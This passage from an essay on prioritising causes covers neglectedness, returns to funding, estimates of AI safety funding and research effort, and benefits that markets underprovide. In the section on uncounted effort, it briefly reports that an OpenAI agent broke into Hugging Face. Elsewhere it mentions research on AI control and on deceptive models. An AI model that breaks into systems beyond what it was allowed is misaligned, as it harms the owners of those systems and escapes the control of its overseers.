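| Logarithmic | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| *a* = 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| *a* = 0.625 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 13 |
| *a* = 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| *a* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* = 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The same difference in spending could make the neglected problem 1,000 times better to fund or, if returns increase with size, four times worse. If the crowded problem is 50 times as important and otherwise similar, a funder should prefer it at *a* = 0.5, but with logarithmic returns she should prefer the neglected one by a factor of 20.

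*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, derives these curves from the projects available to fund. Suppose a funder pays for the best projects first, then lowers her standard. Returns are logarithmic if halving the standard doubles the total she can spend, and *a* is 0.5 if halving it quadruples the total. The post reports that Open Philanthropy modelled the returns to the charity evaluator GiveWell with a curve equivalent to *a* = 0.625, but usually assumes logarithmic returns for grants. In a comment, Cotton-Barratt suggests that a logarithmic curve may suit the search for important breakthroughs, while a power curve may suit fields with a great many slightly useful ways to spend money. For example, a funder who advertises for research proposals may receive many mediocre ones.

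The formula from 80,000 Hours is compatible with all these curves. At *a* = 0.5, a 1% increase in resources achieves 32 times as much in a field 1,000 times as large, so the larger field's tractability score should be 32 times as high. This cancels part of the 1,000-fold difference in neglectedness and leaves the correct 32-fold difference. Someone who gives both problems the same tractability score because she knows little about either has mistakenly assumed logarithmic returns, perhaps without noticing.

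In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, an account of Open Philanthropy's methods, managing director Oehlsen (2024) says that tractability is usually the hardest criterion to assess and that many causes fall in a "vague, middling range". If most causes get middling scores for tractability, their ranking depends mainly on importance and neglectedness.

### When other funders have already compared the options

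Diminishing returns alone don't make neglected problems a better choice. If other funders share the same goals and have good information, they will move money to wherever an extra dollar does the most good, until an extra dollar does the same amount of good everywhere.

A simple model shows how this misleads somebody who knows less than they do. Suppose the good that funding does on a problem is

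(*P* + *u*) ln *r*

Let *r* be the money the problem receives, *P* the merit our funder can see (importance and tractability together), and *u* the merit she can't see, which may be negative. One more unit of money does (*P* + *u*)/*r* of good. If other people's donations are unrelated to *u*, the unseen merit averages zero at every level of funding. She should then expect *P*/*r*, so neglectedness is exactly as useful as diminishing returns suggest.

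Now suppose the other funders can see *u*. Three problems look equally good to her, each with a *P* of 10, but their true merits are 5, 10 and 15. The others have $30 million and divide it in proportion to the true merits.

| Problem | Merit she sees | True merit | Funding | Value she expects per extra $1 million | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | $5 million | 2 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 10 | $10 million | 1 | 1 |
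| C | 10 | 15 | $15 million | 0.67 | 1 |

She thinks the next dollar does three times as much good on problem A as on problem C, but it does the same amount of good on both. Problem A is neglected because it has less merit than it appears to her to have.

Well-informed funders don't need to control all the money. If careless donors had given $5 million to each problem, the well-informed funders could reach the same result with $15 million, by giving nothing to A, $5 million to B and $10 million to C. But they can't take money away. If careless donors had given A $20 million, another $1 million there would do only 0.25 of good. In such a world, a funder can still do less good by following the crowd, but she won't do much more by looking for neglected problems.

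The reply is that most funders don't behave like this. According to Oehlsen, more than 157,000 foundations in 23 countries give away over $150 billion a year, and many choose causes based on their founders' personal commitments. Her main example of a cause neglected as a result is lead poisoning, which accounts for about 1% of the global disease burden but receives less than 0.01% of philanthropic money. She estimates that philanthropists spend 45 cents for each year of healthy life lost to lead, about 100 times that for malaria and tuberculosis, and at least 1,000 times that for cancer.

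These ratios didn't prove that anyone could do much about lead, but some projects have since been very successful. In Bangladesh, researchers found that people were using a lead compound to brighten turmeric. The government fined sellers, and the share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. Open Philanthropy picked this case to illustrate its method, so it is weak evidence of how often work on neglected problems goes this well. It does show that well-informed donors had not already funded every cheap opportunity.

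The objection is therefore strong when it concerns charities whose funders read the same research and share the same aims, because those funders have probably removed most of the large differences between the charities they all know. It is weaker for a comparison between lead poisoning and cancer. Most of the money there comes from people who never compared the two, so large differences are much more likely to remain.

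### Hopeless and unfinished problems

People may neglect a problem because they have tried it and given up. Almost two-thirds of ill health worldwide results from ageing in some way, but 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many scientists avoid working on the causes of ageing because they think these are very hard to treat. The framework is supposed to account for this by giving such problems a low tractability score. But a funder who doesn't know how hard a problem is may give it an average score, even though the neglect itself is a reason to expect lower tractability.

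Still, if nobody has seriously tried to solve a problem, there is no good evidence that it is hopeless. 80,000 Hours points out that people also learn from early work on a new problem whether it deserves more effort. A small test may therefore be worthwhile even if the problem is probably intractable, provided people can learn from the test if it fails.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising 80,000 Hours' framework, raises a different objection, which is that some work does little good until it is finished. A nearly complete vaccine protects nobody, and an AI system that is almost safe might still cause a catastrophe. If a project needs $100 million to succeed, giving it $5 million lets it succeed if it already has $95 million, but achieves nothing if it never raises the rest. The essay concludes that diminishing returns hardly matter for such projects, since someone must do the hard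 parts as well as the easy ones.

This is right when people know how much work remains, but in research they usually don't. Cotton-Barratt argues that when the difficulty of a single problem is unknown, the expected benefit of working on it is again roughly logarithmic. Suppose a vaccine will cost between $1 million and about $1 billion to develop, and each of the ten doublings in spending is equally likely to bring success. The chance of success then rises by ten percentage points each time spending doubles, even though the vaccine is useless until it is finished.

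A long record of failure changes the comparison. If researchers have spent $1 million on one such vaccine without success, the next $1 million has a 10% chance of succeeding. If they have spent $32 million on another without success, five doublings of spending remain, so the next doubling has a 20% chance but costs $32 million. Per dollar, the neglected vaccine is 16 times as good a choice, rather than 32 times as good, as it would seem from past spending alone.

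Returns can also increase for a while. *Against neglectedness* mentions that groundwork can reveal where the easy opportunities are, and that organisations may be able to attempt risky projects only once they are established. In politics, a campaign may achieve nothing until it wins a majority. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase at a very small scale, particularly within one organisation, but thinks this is unusual for a whole problem.

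Money and people may also be scarce at different times. In the discussion of the essay, someone from 80,000 Hours suggests measuring effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. If progress is proportional to effective resources, quadrupling the funding doubles the value of adding one more skilled person. But if progress grows with the logarithm of effective resources, that value depends only on how many people already work on the problem, and more funding doesn't change it. Ample funding can therefore make a field a better place to work, but only if returns diminish slowly enough.

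### Whether to estimate the effect directly

If the factors cancel, they may seem pointless. *Against neglectedness* compares the formula to multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in Westeros, the fictional continent in *Game of Thrones*. On this view, a funder who wants to know the good done per dollar should estimate it directly.

Researchers at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, have proposed a framework that goes partway in this direction. They define tractability as the share of a problem that one more unit of resources would solve. Neglectedness is then one of several things that affect tractability, along with political opposition, the incentives to solve the problem and how much coordination it needs. A funder first looks for problems that are important relative to the money they receive, then judges whether the other influences on tractability are large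 enough to change the order. This gives only a rough ranking, and it still assumes diminishing returns. For difficult, high-stakes decisions, the researchers recommend estimating what the money would achieve instead.

Direct estimates are clearly better where good evidence exists. Medicine that protects a child from malaria through a season costs about $5 to $6.50 a year in several African countries, according to Oehlsen. A funder who also knows how many deaths it prevents can compare it with cancer treatment without knowing the world's total spending on either. Open Philanthropy makes direct estimates where it can. It values a year of healthy life at $100,000 and by 2021 was looking for grants that returned about 1,000 times their cost, or one healthy year for every $100. Oehlsen describes importance, neglectedness and tractability as substitutes for such estimates where they are too difficult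 to make or too prone to error.

The argument for the formula is that "how much of AI safety would $1,000 solve?" is nearly impossible to answer, while "how much would twice as many researchers solve?" is only very hard, because a person can at least imagine a field twice as large. But she still needs some idea of what researchers achieve. The formula can help her organise her guesses and make them easier for others to criticise, but it can't make up for missing evidence about safety research.

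In practice, people also use neglectedness without the other factors. *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change listed the American government's $8 billion a year of direct spending as an argument against working on it. The essay says that an entrepreneur would find it strange to avoid an area because money was flowing in. The comparison is not quite fair, because an entrepreneur can profit by taking customers from a rival, but a charity does no good by doing work that another charity would have done. Still, the $8 billion doesn't show that the next $1 million would be wasted. 80,000 Hours replied that it already considered the gap between AI safety and climate change narrower than the formula alone would suggest.

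### Asking why a problem is neglected

A funder can avoid much of this trouble by asking why others have neglected a problem. If they think it is hopeless or know that somebody is already solving it, their neglect is a reason for caution. If they don't care about the victims, their neglect has no bearing on how much good the money would do by her standards. 80,000 Hours makes this a condition of using the framework, saying neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons.

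It also gives a rule for how much the reason matters. If you care about something *X* times as much as the average person, you should expect to have *X* times as much impact by working on it, judged by your own values. Suppose other funders are well informed but care about some group of victims a tenth as much as our funder does. They stop giving when they think another dollar would do as much good elsewhere, but by her values that dollar would still do ten times as much good for the victims as it would elsewhere.

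These victims receive ten times less money if returns are logarithmic, and 100 times less if *a* is 0.5. Her advantage is tenfold in both cases, so she doesn't need to know the returns curve. The rule also works when other funders are well informed, which is when the amount of money alone is least informative.

Oehlsen uses two such tests. She looks for people whom markets and democracies underrepresent, such as would-be immigrants, who can't vote in the country that excludes them. She also looks for victims whom most funders don't consider. American animal shelters raise about $431 for each animal they take in, while groups campaigning for farm animals raise about one cent for each animal farmed in a year. A person who thinks chickens matter much less than dogs, but not tens of thousands of times less, can expect to find unusually good opportunities in helping farm animals.

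To apply these tests, the funder must be honest about her own values. If she cares more than others because she has exaggerated the danger, her large *X* is a mistake, and so is her apparent advantage. A problem may also be neglected for more than one reason. Research that would benefit distant generations might receive little money both because people undervalue those generations and because nobody knows how to help them.

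### Applying this to risk reduction

Much of the harm from a dangerous technology may fall on people who have no say in how much others spend to prevent it. Suppose a country has 5% of the world's population, a disaster would hurt everyone equally, and the country's government counts only the benefits to its own citizens. The government will stop spending on prevention when another dollar brings its citizens only one dollar's worth of safety. That dollar would still bring the world $20 worth of safety, so someone who counts everybody equally has an *X* of 20. Counting future generations would raise *X* further. This is a good reason to expect governments to spend too little on preventing global catastrophes.

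The argument from neglectedness doesn't apply equally to everything people call safety work. Companies already have a reason to stop an AI system from giving their customers wrong answers, because customers will pay for a more reliable one. If philanthropists spend little on this, it may be because companies are already doing it. Making it harder for criminals to use the system against strangers is more likely to be neglected for a bad reason, since the strangers are not the company's customers.

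Some of the past neglect may also have had a good reason. If Amodei is right that early models were too limited to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, people who waited for better models missed little. Funders who specialise in AI safety follow the same research and share many aims, so they have probably spread their money until an extra dollar does about as much good in any of the projects they all know about. A donor choosing between two of these projects therefore can't learn much from their budgets about which one to fund.

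The technology's arrival date also affects marginal impact, because a safety field that is neglected now may no longer be neglected by then. Safety research has to be ready when people need it, so its impact depends on how much it adds to what they will know at that time. Suppose a safety field has received $1 billion so far and will have received $8 billion in total by the time a dangerous system arrives. With logarithmic returns, an extra $1 million today adds only an eighth as much to knowledge on that date as the current $1 billion total would suggest, because later researchers would have taken many of the same opportunities.

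Early money can still be worth more than this if it trains people who later lead the field, or if it starts experiments that take years and can't be hurried. A funder who gives because a field is neglected now should therefore be able to name something that later, larger budgets could not buy. One example might be advance warning of a danger, since no amount of money can provide it after the danger has arrived.

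### Applying this to benefit promotion

Companies that sell a technology's benefits are a little like the well-informed funders in the model, because they study their markets closely and move money to wherever they expect the most profit. If nobody is developing a product that rich customers would want, the most likely explanation is that it is too hard or too expensive to make. A philanthropist who sees the gap as an opportunity probably knows less about it than those companies do.

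A crowded field may still be a good choice if enough is at stake. Coefficient Giving estimates the effect of adding $20 billion to the world's research and development, which already receives about $2 trillion a year. If growth rises in proportion to this 1% increase in funding, one year's productivity growth goes from 1% to 1.01%, and everyone's income is 0.01% higher in later years. With world income at roughly $100 trillion a year, the gain is about $10 billion a year, so the $20 billion pays for itself in two years. If *a* were 0.5 instead, growth would rise half as much and recovering the money would take four years. The gain is large despite the crowding because research and development affects nearly everyone.

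Companies and philanthropists also value benefits differently. A company values a dollar from a poor customer the same as a dollar from a rich one. Open Philanthropy assumes that raising anyone's income by 1% does equal good, so an extra dollar does 100 times as much good for someone who lives on $500 a year as for someone who lives on $50,000. By this standard, a funder's *X* is 100 for products that would help the poorer person. Benefits that markets leave out are therefore neglected for a bad reason much more often than benefits that markets supply.

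A cheap medical test for people living on $500 a year and a safeguard that protects people in other countries from an engineered disease can both be underfunded for reasons unrelated to their merit. A faster coding assistant and a more reliable one both have paying customers, even though the faster one looks like benefit promotion and the more reliable one like safety work.

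## How much goes into AI safety and how much into AI

Philanthropists gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are sums of the figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people looking for grants. Manifund, itself a small funder, took the figures from grant databases, job advertisements and private communications, and warns that many are best guesses.

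| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

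The 2026 total is probably too high. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, and the grants it had published or named by November came to about $530 million. Longview has taken down the web page that gave its $200 million target. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large part of OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in this area, but it had not published a list by November. If Coefficient Giving stops at $530 million, Longview gives no more than in 2025 and the OpenAI Foundation gives only $130 million, the total falls to about $1.1 billion, which is still about twice the 2025 total.

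Smaller errors also inflate the totals. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and Manifund counts everything from the Survival and Flourishing Fund as AI safety. About 86% of the fund's money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted grantees by what their websites say they do.

These totals leave out most of what governments and companies spend. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a research fund of more than £27 million, with contributions from several AI companies. In October the chip maker Nvidia promised five years of computing power, which it values at $250 million, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Companies' own safety teams could add much more. If AI companies employed 500 people on safety at $1 million each per year, including computing, they would spend $500 million a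 year.

### Staff and papers

Organisations that work on AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research and 500 worked on policy, forecasting or advocacy. These estimates come largely from the organisations' websites. They include about 75 people at the AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office, and about 105 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together. The figure for the three companies is probably too low, because people can work on safety without belonging to a team with "safety" in its name. The estimates also leave out many academics who spend only part of their time on AI safety.

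*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looked at what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish, but warned that this may be a poor guide to how much of their research is on safety. A company may publish its safety research to help its reputation while keeping its most valuable work on new models secret. Safety would then look like a larger share of its research than it is.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* provides the newest count of safety papers across the field. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. Of these, 2,328, or 4.2%, were classified as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year. The definition of safety was fairly narrow, because papers on truthfulness,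 reliability and fairness went into other categories.

The growth is very uneven. The study found 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 on training models to behave as intended. It found only nine on control, which means preventing harm even if a model works against its users, and three on biological risks. Researchers publish much of their safety work outside these conferences, which partly explains the small numbers.

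Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that an older study by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found that safety was only 2% of AI research. ETO's *AI safety* counts 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author in the United States. These were 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. That is 24 times as many safety papers as the study of three conferences found, but safety's share was smaller because the observatory also covered far more research on other topics.

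Neither study could use a standard definition of AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the observatory had to write its own because no journal or research archive has settled what belongs in the field. Some studies count only technical work done before a system's release, whereas *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) focuses on what happens after people start using it.

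### How the ratio changes with the definition

Companies invest far more in AI than philanthropists give to AI safety. If companies spend $500 billion a year on AI, as assumed earlier, they spend about $270 for every dollar philanthropists are expected to give to safety in 2026. OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

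A wider definition of safety makes the gap much smaller. Companies also pay to make their products reliable, protect them from hackers and filter harmful content. If this work took 1% of the $500 billion, it would come to $5 billion, more than twice what philanthropists are expected to give. The ratio would then fall from 270 to 73.

It is often unclear whether an item belongs in the total. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion of cheaper access to its cybersecurity tools, plus training and support, for water utilities, electricity grids, community banks and similar organisations (The Standard, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). This counts as risk reduction, because criminals can use AI to attack such organisations. But the $1 billion is mostly a discount on OpenAI's own products. Providing them may cost the company much less than that,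 and the offer could also win it customers.

| What counts as safety | Compared with | Dollars or papers for each one on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy expected in 2026 ($1.85 billion) | AI spending, if it is $500 billion a year | 270 |
| The same, plus OpenAI's $1 billion cyberdefence offer | AI spending, if it is $500 billion a year | 175 |
| Philanthropy, plus an assumed $5 billion for reliability, security and filtering | AI spending, if it is $500 billion a year | 73 |
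| Philanthropy expected in 2026 | OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 | 66 |
| 106 papers on five topics close to catastrophic risk, 2019–2026 | All other papers at the three conferences | 525 |
| All safety papers, 2019–2026 | All other papers at the three conferences | 23 |
| Safety papers in 2026 | All other papers at the conferences that year | 11 |
| Philanthropy expected in 2026 | The OpenAI Foundation's announced grants for health and communities ($375 million) | 0.2 |

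The five topics are tests for dangerous capabilities, deception by models, control, biological risks, and models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. This definition is too strict, since interpretability work might also help prevent a catastrophe. Two equally careful people could choose 525 and 11 papers from the same set.

The last row reverses the usual picture, because philanthropists are expected to give about five times as much to AI safety as the OpenAI Foundation has announced for health and communities. The benefit side of this comparison counts only that one foundation. It leaves out Schmidt Sciences, for example, a charity that spends more of its AI money on beneficial uses and faster progress than on safety. Still, the comparison is closer to a choice that a funder actually faces than the ratio of 270, which describes only how society as a whole divides its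 effort. A foundation can move money from a safety project to a medical one, but it can't redirect the money that companies spend on data centres.

### New money from AI companies

Much of the expected growth in philanthropy comes from people and organisations that own shares in AI companies. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that philanthropists could have assets of about $370 billion and spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes. Chuzeville cautions that only part of this would reach AI safety, since donors have to sell their shares, decide how quickly to give the money away and choose among causes. If 2% of the $37 billion went to safety, that would be $740 million a year, more than all the philanthropic money in Manifund's list for 2025.

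These fortunes could also shrink. In November 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, but Nairametrics reports that the company had hoped for $1.4 trillion. It also reports that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to $15–20 billion. OpenAI also postponed selling shares to the public, which limits its owners' easiest way to turn their wealth into grants.

The OpenAI Foundation funds work on both the benefits and the risks of AI. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but it made only about $41 million of grants that year. Its chair, Bret Taylor, later wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the problems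 AI may cause. He did not say how much each would receive, but he expected the foundation to spend at least $1 billion within a year on these and its other programmes.

So far the foundation has favoured health in the grants it has announced. It began in April with $100 million for research on Alzheimer's disease. Its largest single grant by September was another $100 million, to help people get treatment for hepatitis C, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that no single institution has enough reason to pay for. Together these come to at least $325 million for health, 2.5 times the $130 million the foundation was finalising for resilience in June.

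Other grants are harder to classify. Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* reports $250 million for research on "economic futures", which could help people share in the gains from AI or protect them from losing their jobs. The foundation is also giving $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, some of which are only beginning to explore how AI could help them, as it explains in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

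Resilience may have received more since June. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. If this includes all $625 million for the health, economic and community programmes above, at most $375 million is left for resilience and everything else. Only some of the resilience money would pay for work on catastrophic risk, because the programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on children.

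The same grants allow a comparison within biotechnology. Even if biosecurity received the whole $130 million for resilience, the foundation would be spending 2.5 times as much on health, and if it received a quarter, ten times as much. These ratios are much smaller than 270 because they compare two programmes of one charity rather than philanthropy with a whole industry. Health and biosecurity also overlap, as they did with Bostrom's vaccines. The public datasets include some on epidemiology, which could help people contain an engineered disease as well as an ordinary one.

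### Effort that the counts miss

After one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said in August that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, The Standard reports. Any engineers it moves from improving models to securing those systems will be reducing risk, but they won't appear in a count of safety researchers. Totals of safety spending also leave out the income a company gives up by releasing a model later, which for a large company could easily exceed its safety team's budget.

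Counting people becomes a harder way to measure research effort when AI systems do some of the research. For example, classifying the 55,794 conference abstracts at two minutes each would have taken one person about 1,900 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The language model did this without adding anyone to the number of safety researchers. If each of the 1,100 people in the field had AI systems doing as much work as four more people, their output could grow fivefold while their number stayed the same.

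Computing will then make up more of the cost of safety research. Manifund lists a new fund from the company Mercor that will pay for researchers' use of AI models as well as their time. Nvidia's promise to British researchers is entirely computing power. Dollar figures capture some of this shift, but the value of donated computing depends on the price the donor puts on it.

Automation doesn't necessarily help safety more than other work, since the systems that help safety researchers also help the people building the next model. If both groups become five times as productive, the ratio of their output doesn't change. If a company gives most of its computing to the people building models, safety falls behind even if it hires more safety researchers. The share of computing that each company gives to safety would therefore be a better measure of its investment in safety than the number of safety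 researchers, but outsiders can learn that share only if the company discloses it.

Paper counts will probably become less useful too. Once AI systems can do much of the work of writing a paper, a tenfold increase in papers may reflect a much smaller increase in knowledge.

### Whether AI safety is still neglected

There is a strong case that AI safety is no longer as neglected as it was a few years ago. Manifund's database covers $3.5 billion in AI safety grants going back to 2007, and the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 is more than half of that. Some funding rounds are also much larger than expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons, a new service that helps donors choose grants, expected its first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45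 million.

In September Coefficient Giving invited people to start new AI safety organisations and offered some of them $200 million or more once they were ready to grow. Since it had to advertise for founders, it seems to be short of good organisations more than of money. If so, another large donation to the field might achieve little until somebody trains people to use it.

The field also depends less on these funders than it used to. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that five of the nine safety papers at the main conferences in 2019 were connected to a safety organisation or funder it tracked, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. It estimates that it missed about a tenth of such connections, far too few to explain the change. University and company researchers now produce most of these papers without the specialist funders, and would presumably have written many of them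 anyway.

People who think AI safety is still neglected can answer that much of the new work may not address the worst dangers. The study didn't assess how much each paper would reduce existential risk, because language models judge this badly and people disagree about it. Nine papers on control in almost eight years is very few, even allowing for work published elsewhere. AI safety could therefore be crowded as a field and still contain a neglected topic.

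Small projects may also struggle to find money while large funders look for more projects to support. A grant round called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in 2026, and its reviewers endorsed 91 of them. It funded 33 projects with its $1 million, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. Some may have found money elsewhere, and an endorsement doesn't prove that a project would have succeeded. But this is better evidence of a shortage than the ratio of safety spending to data centre spending, because it concerns particular projects that more money could have funded.

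The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AI about 12 times as much as biosecurity in 2025, but AI safety may also be the more important problem. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally tractable, a donor who knew only that fund's grants and thought AI safety was ten times as important would slightly prefer biosecurity. A donor who thought it was 50 times as important would prefer AI safety.

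The money also comes from very few people. Coefficient Giving, which relies mainly on Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, provided about 72% of the philanthropic total in 2025, and Moskovitz is paying for almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. If these two donors changed their minds, AI safety could quickly become neglected again. Promised money doesn't always arrive. According to Manifund, the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have come.

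On balance, it is no longer reasonable to treat AI safety as a whole as neglected compared with other philanthropic causes. Some kinds of work are still neglected, including some that wealthy AI investors have a reason to avoid. For instance, campaigns for strict limits on AI could reduce the value of the shares that pay for much of the new philanthropy. Some funders have tried to avoid this conflict of interest. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient Giving says that by default it will donate its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

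Future safety funding is also uncertain because it depends on AI wealth. If AI shares fell sharply, donors would have less to give just as companies were looking to cut costs. Companies might build new systems more slowly, which would reduce some of the danger, but criminals could still misuse existing systems.

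## Benefits that do not arrive by themselves

If AI safety as a whole is no longer short of money, the case for putting it first depends more on whether markets will deliver most of the benefits. Companies deliver benefits that customers will pay for, but they choose what to develop based on their own profits, which are usually a tiny part of what an innovation is worth.

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. In Nordhaus's model, a company that finds a cheaper way to make something cuts its price by less than its costs have fallen and keeps the difference as extra profit. He estimated that the company keeps about 7% of the saving in the first year, and assumed that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as patents expire and rivals copy the idea.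 If an invention saves $100 million a year, the inventor makes about $7 million of extra profit in the first year. Ten years later, the inventor makes less than $1 million a year from it, and users keep the rest of the saving.

Nordhaus's estimates of the average share range from 1.3% to 3.3%, but the share varies widely between industries. Drug companies seem to keep a substantial share while their patents last, whereas farming became much more productive without becoming very profitable. Nordhaus counts only profits above the normal return on an investment, so the 2.2% excludes what innovators earn to recover their research costs and make that normal return.

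This partly supports Amodei, because the public gets nearly all the value of the innovations that companies bring to market. But some innovations are never developed because the developer's share would be too small. Nordhaus shows that the extra profit is roughly the innovator's share times the percentage improvement times the amount people spend on the product. A treatment that halves the cost of managing a disease would therefore earn about $350 million in its first year if patients spend $10 billion a year on the disease, but only $700,000 if they spend $20 million, even though the two diseases might have the same number of patients. The same formula explains why companies invest so much in AI even though rivals soon copy them, because a small share of an enormous market is still a lot of money.

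### The return on research

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) estimate what research is worth to everyone by imagining that a country stops all innovation for one year and then resumes the same projects. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who modelled the risks of AI.) The United States would save a year's spending on research and development, about 2.7% of GDP, but would reach every later level of productivity a year late. Since income per person grows by about 1.8% a year, people would be about 1.8% poorer in every later year. At a discount rate of 5%, this permanent loss is worth 1.8% ÷ 0.05, or 36% of a year's GDP. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar of research.

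They then change the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Benefit per $1 of research |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| The benefits start 10 years later | $8.10 |
| The benefits start 20 years later | $4.90 |
| The costs include businesses' net investment in equipment and buildings | $5.30 |
| Official statistics overstate inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year | $21.50 |
| The benefits include longer lives, on modest assumptions | $15.80 |

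Jones and Summers consider $5 a conservative estimate and think allowing for health or for errors in measuring inflation could easily raise it to $10 or $20.

These are averages over all research, and a funder needs to know what the next dollar would do. Jones and Summers argue that it may do nearly as well as the average, because people are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups had almost no relation to the start-ups' later returns. Satellite navigation relies on general relativity, though nobody studying the theory was trying to build it, and research on bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs later gave biotechnology its method for copying genes. The argument is strong for basic research, about 17% of American research spending, but weaker for the next version of an existing product, because the company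 can ask its customers what they want.

The calculation gives good reason to doubt that markets supply as much research as people would collectively want to pay for. It includes government research, so taxpayers already fund some of the research that companies don't. It doesn't show that research is worth more than safety. A year without innovation is the reverse of what Ord calls an advancement, and the $13.30 depends on discounting the future at 5%.

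### People who cannot pay

Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, but only with a huge effort from charities and governments. He points out that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without help from philanthropists, but he doesn't expect the same of medicine. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in the region and $75,000 in the United States, so a company that wants to recover the cost of a new drug will focus first on American patients.

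The vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, shows what can be done about this. Pneumococcus killed roughly 800,000 young children in 2000, most of them in poor countries. American regulators licensed a vaccine for children that year, but it was expensive and did not cover some strains common in Africa and Asia. Manufacturers had little reason to build factories for countries that could not afford their prices.

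In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion through an *advance market commitment*. This is a promise to top up the price of a vaccine that doesn't yet exist or isn't yet available, if it meets a set standard and poor countries ask for it. Manufacturers received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses they had agreed to supply, and at most $3.50 for the rest. Children began receiving vaccines under the scheme at the end of 2010, about ten years after the first American licence.

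Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who worked on the design, reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had been immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives, or about one for every 210 children. At that rate, if a programme could have reached 30 million children a year from the start, each year of delay led to about 140,000 deaths. But part of the delay was unavoidable, because companies did not have vaccines covering more of the relevant strains until 2009 and 2010.

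People also disagree about how much the commitment achieved. GSK and Pfizer were already far along in developing their vaccines when donors agreed the terms, and Médecins Sans Frontières complained that much of the subsidy went to two very profitable companies. Kremer and his colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, and found that pneumococcal coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. The comparison is useful evidence, but the two vaccines also differed in other ways, such as how soon manufacturers could produce enough doses.

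Dividing $1.5 billion by 700,000 lives gives about $2,100 per life, which would be very cheap. But that figure leaves out what donors and governments spent on the rest of the price and on delivering the vaccine. It also includes children who would have got the vaccine without the commitment.

### Nuclear power

Rich customers can miss out on a benefit too. Amodei lists nuclear power among the technologies that work well but have done much less good than they could because of "regulations or misplaced fears". He thinks opponents of a technology seldom stop individuals from adopting it, and that the technologies that are held back tend to depend on collective political decisions. Nuclear power depends on such decisions because individuals can't buy their own reactors the way they buy phones.

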